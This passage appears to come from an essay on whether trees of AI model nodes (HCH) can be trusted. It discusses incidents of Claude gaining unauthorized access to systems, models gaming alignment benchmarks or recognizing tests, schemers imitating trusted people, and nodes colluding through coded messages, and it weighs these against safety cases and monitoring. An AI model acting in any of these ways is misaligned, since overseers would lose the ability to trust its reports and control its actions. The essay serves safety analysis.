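A model can have a far longer track record than any person, and its developer can search that record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs that a model had reached the internet, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The scan found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other people's systems, and no others as serious. But a search can still miss incidents if it doesn't cover the right transcripts. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three of the four, because it missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access.

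A long record is useful because a tree needs extremely reliable nodes. If a worker has answered $n$ questions without one bad answer, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on questions of that kind is below about $3/n$. For a tree of 111,111 nodes to have less than a 1% chance of containing any bad answer, we need

$$n > \frac{3 \times 111{,}111}{0.01} \approx 33 \text{ million}$$

At fifteen minutes per question, Hugh would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to build up this record. A developer could build it up much sooner by running many instances of a model at once.

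But this covers only "questions of that kind". The councillors have the same difficulty with Hugh, and they make up for it by relying on what they know about people in general.

In one respect, though, a model's record is more relevant to the job than Hugh's. Hugh has lived his whole life as one continuous person, so waking up as a copy with a single question would be deeply strange to him. People have already observed how the model behaves when it starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

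The record also belongs to a particular set of weights, so when a developer trains a new model, much of the evidence about it comes from its predecessors. Scores on safety tests help less than one might hope. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training process has simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks. A councillor would have a similar worry about a candidate who had seen the interview questions in advance.

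Models have the clearest advantage over people in selection and briefing. A developer can train several models, discard most of them, copy the best one exactly, and test the same weights that will later do the job. Nobody can retrain Hugh to change his views on beans, or test him on a million menus without his noticing. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith suggested increasing a model's ability only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then testing it with its ability fixed at that level before giving it more freedom.

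Tests are less informative if a model can recognize them, or if it can mistake a real situation for a test. In all four incidents that Anthropic found, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the real internet. A developer therefore needs to know how a model behaves both when it thinks something is at stake and when it thinks nothing is.

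### Does a safe node have to resemble a person?

A shared human nature is the hardest of these grounds to replace. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nothing like current training would give it to a model. They expect that rewarding good behaviour will instead produce a mix of strange drives that happen to lead to good behaviour during training. Evolution did something similar to people, who developed a taste for ice cream and invented condoms. They argue that a very powerful AI with such drives would pursue whatever it most wanted and make the world worthless to us.

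Carlsmith thinks the strange drives are quite plausible but doubts that they doom us. He wrote this shortly before starting a job at Anthropic, though he was speaking only for himself. One reason for his doubt is that models learn human concepts such as honesty very early, from human writing. Evolution couldn't make people care directly about passing on their genes, because no early human had that concept. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but training can at least make use of the concept.

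His main reason is that a model doesn't need exactly the right values unless we plan to let it reshape the whole future. Roughly the right values may be enough for a model that follows instructions and refuses dangerous options. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. The second AI is slightly alien, but it might still refuse to lie whenever refusing matters. Two honest people can also disagree about unusual cases, and we don't usually conclude that one of them is dangerous.

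Carlsmith compares this to recognizing cats. A program can sort photographs reliably even though its concept of a cat differs from ours and it misclassifies certain doctored images. The difference would matter much more if the program had to produce the most catlike image possible. He suspects that refusing harmful actions is more like sorting photographs than like producing the perfect cat.

Most of a node's work is like sorting photographs too. But Carlsmith's standard of safety is avoiding catastrophe, and a small tilt can meet it and still spoil the answer. Suppose the nodes at five successive levels of a tree each raise one caterer's score by 2%. By the top, its advantage is

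$$1.02^5 - 1 \approx 10\%$$

That is easily enough to decide a close tender. So a model with slightly odd values might be safe by Carlsmith's standard and still award the contract to the wrong firm.

Carlsmith also grants that alien motives make behaviour harder to predict. If Hugh has a weakness, the councillors have probably seen it in somebody else, whereas a model's weaknesses may be unlike any person's. Carlsmith says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances for power "seems extremely dangerous", but he is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability. The first nodes would presumably be intermediate, but a successful tree would be much more capable than its nodes.

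### Imitating someone trustworthy

One way to supply a base case is to train the model to imitate Hugh and rely on people's trust in him. Suppose its answers match his on every question in a long test. The model might be producing whatever Hugh would say, or it might be a schemer that answers like Hugh for now, and the test can't distinguish the two.

Hubinger accepts this. He thinks a model that merely behaves like the person, with no other guarantee, is clearly unsafe to put in a tree and probably unsafe even to train. This is why he wants a myopic model, one that is really *trying* to imitate and nothing more. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ a possible answer, $V$ the value of everything that happens afterwards, and $d$ a measure of how far an answer is from the one HCH would give. An ordinary long-range planner and Hubinger's imitator would then choose

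$$a_{\text{planner}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[V \mid a], \qquad a_{\text{imitator}} = \arg\min_a d\big(a, \mathrm{HCH}(q)\big)$$

The planner has a reason to lie if an honest answer would lead the operators to replace it. The imitator has no such reason, because its objective doesn't include future outcomes. It can still think about the future. If HCH would reply with a ten-year plan, the imitator has to work out that plan, but only to give the same reply.

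Yudkowsky thought this first step, finding a kind of model that can do such work without deceiving anyone, was the hard part. In his view, an AI that designs something with large, lasting effects on the world has to reason about those effects somewhere, even if all its parts are short-sighted. He compared the parts to a computer's transistors, which don't have models of the future either. Harmless nodes could therefore add up to a dangerous planner, as in his example of good people operating a computer by hand.

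A commenter who tried to extend Yudkowsky's view argued that an imitation good enough to copy the useful planning will also copy any deception, and that one that misses the deception will probably miss the planning. Hubinger agreed that imitating a deceiver produces deception. His solution is to imitate something that wouldn't deceive. HCH has to be imitated because it is far too large to run.

Another commenter doubted that an optimizer would care only about imitation. To imitate a capable thinker, it has to plan, direct its own thinking and reason about distant consequences, and the commenter thought that a system able to do all this is already close to having goals of its own. Hubinger pointed to a formal decision theory as evidence that a pure imitator is possible, though he admitted the theory was less natural than he would like. A critic replied that an agent using this theory would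 reason badly about any agents inside its own simulation, which is a problem if it has to simulate a tree of many copies of Hugh.

Hubinger agrees that simply training a model to imitate HCH would most likely produce one with the wrong goal. Even if he is right about all this, someone would still have to find a training method that produces the right kind of imitator. Trust in the tree would then depend again on Hugh, including his views on meat, and all of Wei Dai's doubts about unfamiliar situations would still apply.

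### Giving the model good values

A developer could also leave Hugh out and try to train good values into the model directly, as Anthropic does with its constitution, though such training doesn't always carry over to new situations. Wei Dai thought this might even be an improvement, because AI development could be a chance to move power from people, who are probably unsafe, to systems designed for safety from the beginning. One reader was pessimistic, because it seemed very difficult to build such a system without relying on people in some way to decide what counts as good behaviour. People write the constitution, for example, and judge whether the results look right.

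The best values for a node also differ slightly from those of a good person. Christiano imagined an AI that effectively pursued his long-term values. It would probably take power away from him in the short term to expand faster and keep him safer, so he called it aligned but not corrigible. On a much smaller scale, a node that cares deeply about children's health might put the bean chilli first when the council asked about value for money. A corrigible node would ask the council how much health should count, since the ranking depends on it.

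Carlsmith wants an AI to reject any action that is itself dishonest, rather than try to minimize the number of lies in the world, which could justify one lie now to prevent five later. The same distinction applies to nodes in an HCH tree. Suppose each node wanted the *tree's* final answer to be unbiased. A node that suspected the others of favouring beans might mark the bean chilli down to compensate. But the other nodes have the same weights and the same suspicion, so they would all mark it down, and the tree would end up biased against beans. A node that gives its honest view avoids this problem.

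The weight the model gives to honesty also matters. If it is too low, the model may abandon honesty when the stakes are high, and if it is too high, the model might refuse to rank the caterers at all in case the ranking misleads someone. Carlsmith also worries that a model with a long-range goal may find another harmful route that technically breaks no rule, such as a menu comparison in which every sentence is true but the overall impression is false.

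### Storing less in each node

The symmetry objection is about what a worker brings to the task, so a developer might try using models that bring less. A model that has learned only to compare prices has no views on beans. But some node in the tree has to decide whether "value" includes health, and a model probably can't do that well without broad training on human writing, which could also give it a view on beans. Narrow training could still make some nodes safer, and the node that checks whether 3.10 is less than 3.40 doesn't need a language model.

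Another possibility is to use different models at different nodes. Copies of one model can share a resolution without exchanging any messages, while models from different developers have had less chance to. Suppose a developer picks one of four models at random for each node, and one of the four secretly wants a particular firm to win. If its scheme needs five particular nodes to play their parts, the chance that it gets all five is

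$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^5 \approx 0.1\%$$

A simple preference for that firm doesn't need all five and would still affect about a quarter of the nodes. Mixing also wouldn't help with a preference that all four models had picked up from similar training data. Such shared preferences could be common, given how many errors models from different companies share.

Using more models also makes it more likely that at least one is bad. If each has an independent 5% chance of having a serious hidden aim, the chance that at least one of the four does is

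$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$$

Mixing models therefore makes a coordinated plan much harder to carry out, but makes it more likely that at least one model in the tree has a bad goal. This may be a good tradeoff if the answers are checked carefully, since one dishonest model would disagree with the others. It looks worse if a single bad answer can do serious harm.

### What short tasks still add

If something else supplies the base case, short tasks can still make a tree safer. Carlsmith explains one reason in *Scheming AIs*. In his example, you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. An AI suggests one step at a time and cares only whether you approve of the step it has just suggested. If you can recognize good steps, the AI's best strategy is to suggest steps that work. The AI might then help you make the billion dollars without caring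 whether you do.

This depends on checking being easier than inventing, which is often true. Finding a bug in a large program is hard, but confirming it is easier once somebody has pointed it out. Carlsmith thinks much useful safety research is like this, including short experiments and security tests. If the checking fails, he expects plans that look good but don't work, which are much better than plans for taking over the world.

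A tree divides its work into pieces that someone might check. An auditor could verify one fifteen-minute answer about menu prices against the menus, which would be much harder with a month of tangled reasoning. But short tasks alone don't make a node safe. The AI in the example was safe because its only goal was approval for the current step, while a node with an older goal could use its fifteen minutes to pursue that goal.

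Carlsmith lists four reasons why someone might still be pessimistic:

- The most important tasks may be too difficult even to check.
- Developers may not know how to give a model only short-term goals.
- It may be easy to turn a short-term planner into a dangerous long-term one.
- Models trained on long-range goals may simply be more competitive.

A tree is especially exposed to the third, since joining short pieces of thinking into long plans is what it is for.

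Good values and short horizons can also conflict. Carlsmith points out that a lab wants its model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, so the lab is using short conversations to train the model to behave as if it cared about the distant future. He thinks developers might protect the distant future in other ways, such as having people judge a plan's long-term effects. But a node sees so little of the plan that both it and the person checking its answer may be unable to judge those effects.

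### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains one for its own models. Anthropic argued, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It concluded that the risk was low. Ten months earlier, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

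Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Examples in that report that were missing from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

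Limited capability is a poor reason to trust a tree, because a tree is meant to combine workers of limited ability into something far more capable. Single models may not stay limited for long either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

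A safety case for a tree of model nodes would therefore have to assess the capabilities of the whole tree and provide evidence about how nodes answer the questions they actually receive. Deep in the tree, another model has written the question, no user is present, and the prompt may be a few words with no explanation. Good behaviour in ordinary conversations might not carry over to these conditions. A developer could collect thousands of these subquestions and use them to repeat the test of swapping two caterers' menus. Doing the same with whole trees would show whether small biases add up.

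The case would have to show that separate nodes can't work together towards a hidden end, either by passing coded messages or by each guessing which part to play. The test with the favoured firm would be a start, and it would also test the developer's checks. If the checks missed nodes cooperating for a firm the developer had taught them to favour, the checks would deserve little trust when they found nothing in the real model.

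The evidence also shouldn't all depend on the same assumption. In its report, Anthropic claims that severe, general misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gives four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and direct tests of the new ones, and each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. But if the models can recognize tests, several could fail at once, much as three copies of Hugh can all give the same wrong answer.

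An aim that appears only on rare occasions would be the hardest to rule out. A model that behaves well until the whole national food budget depends on one answer could answer 33 million ordinary questions without revealing that aim. The developer could stage such an occasion, but the model might recognize it as a test. Anthropic lists both problems among the limitations of its own case. It says that models may be more aware of tests than it believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Without better ways to find such an aim, a developer would have to make sure that no single answer decides that much. The council, for instance, could use the tree for one school at a time and have a person check and sign every contract.
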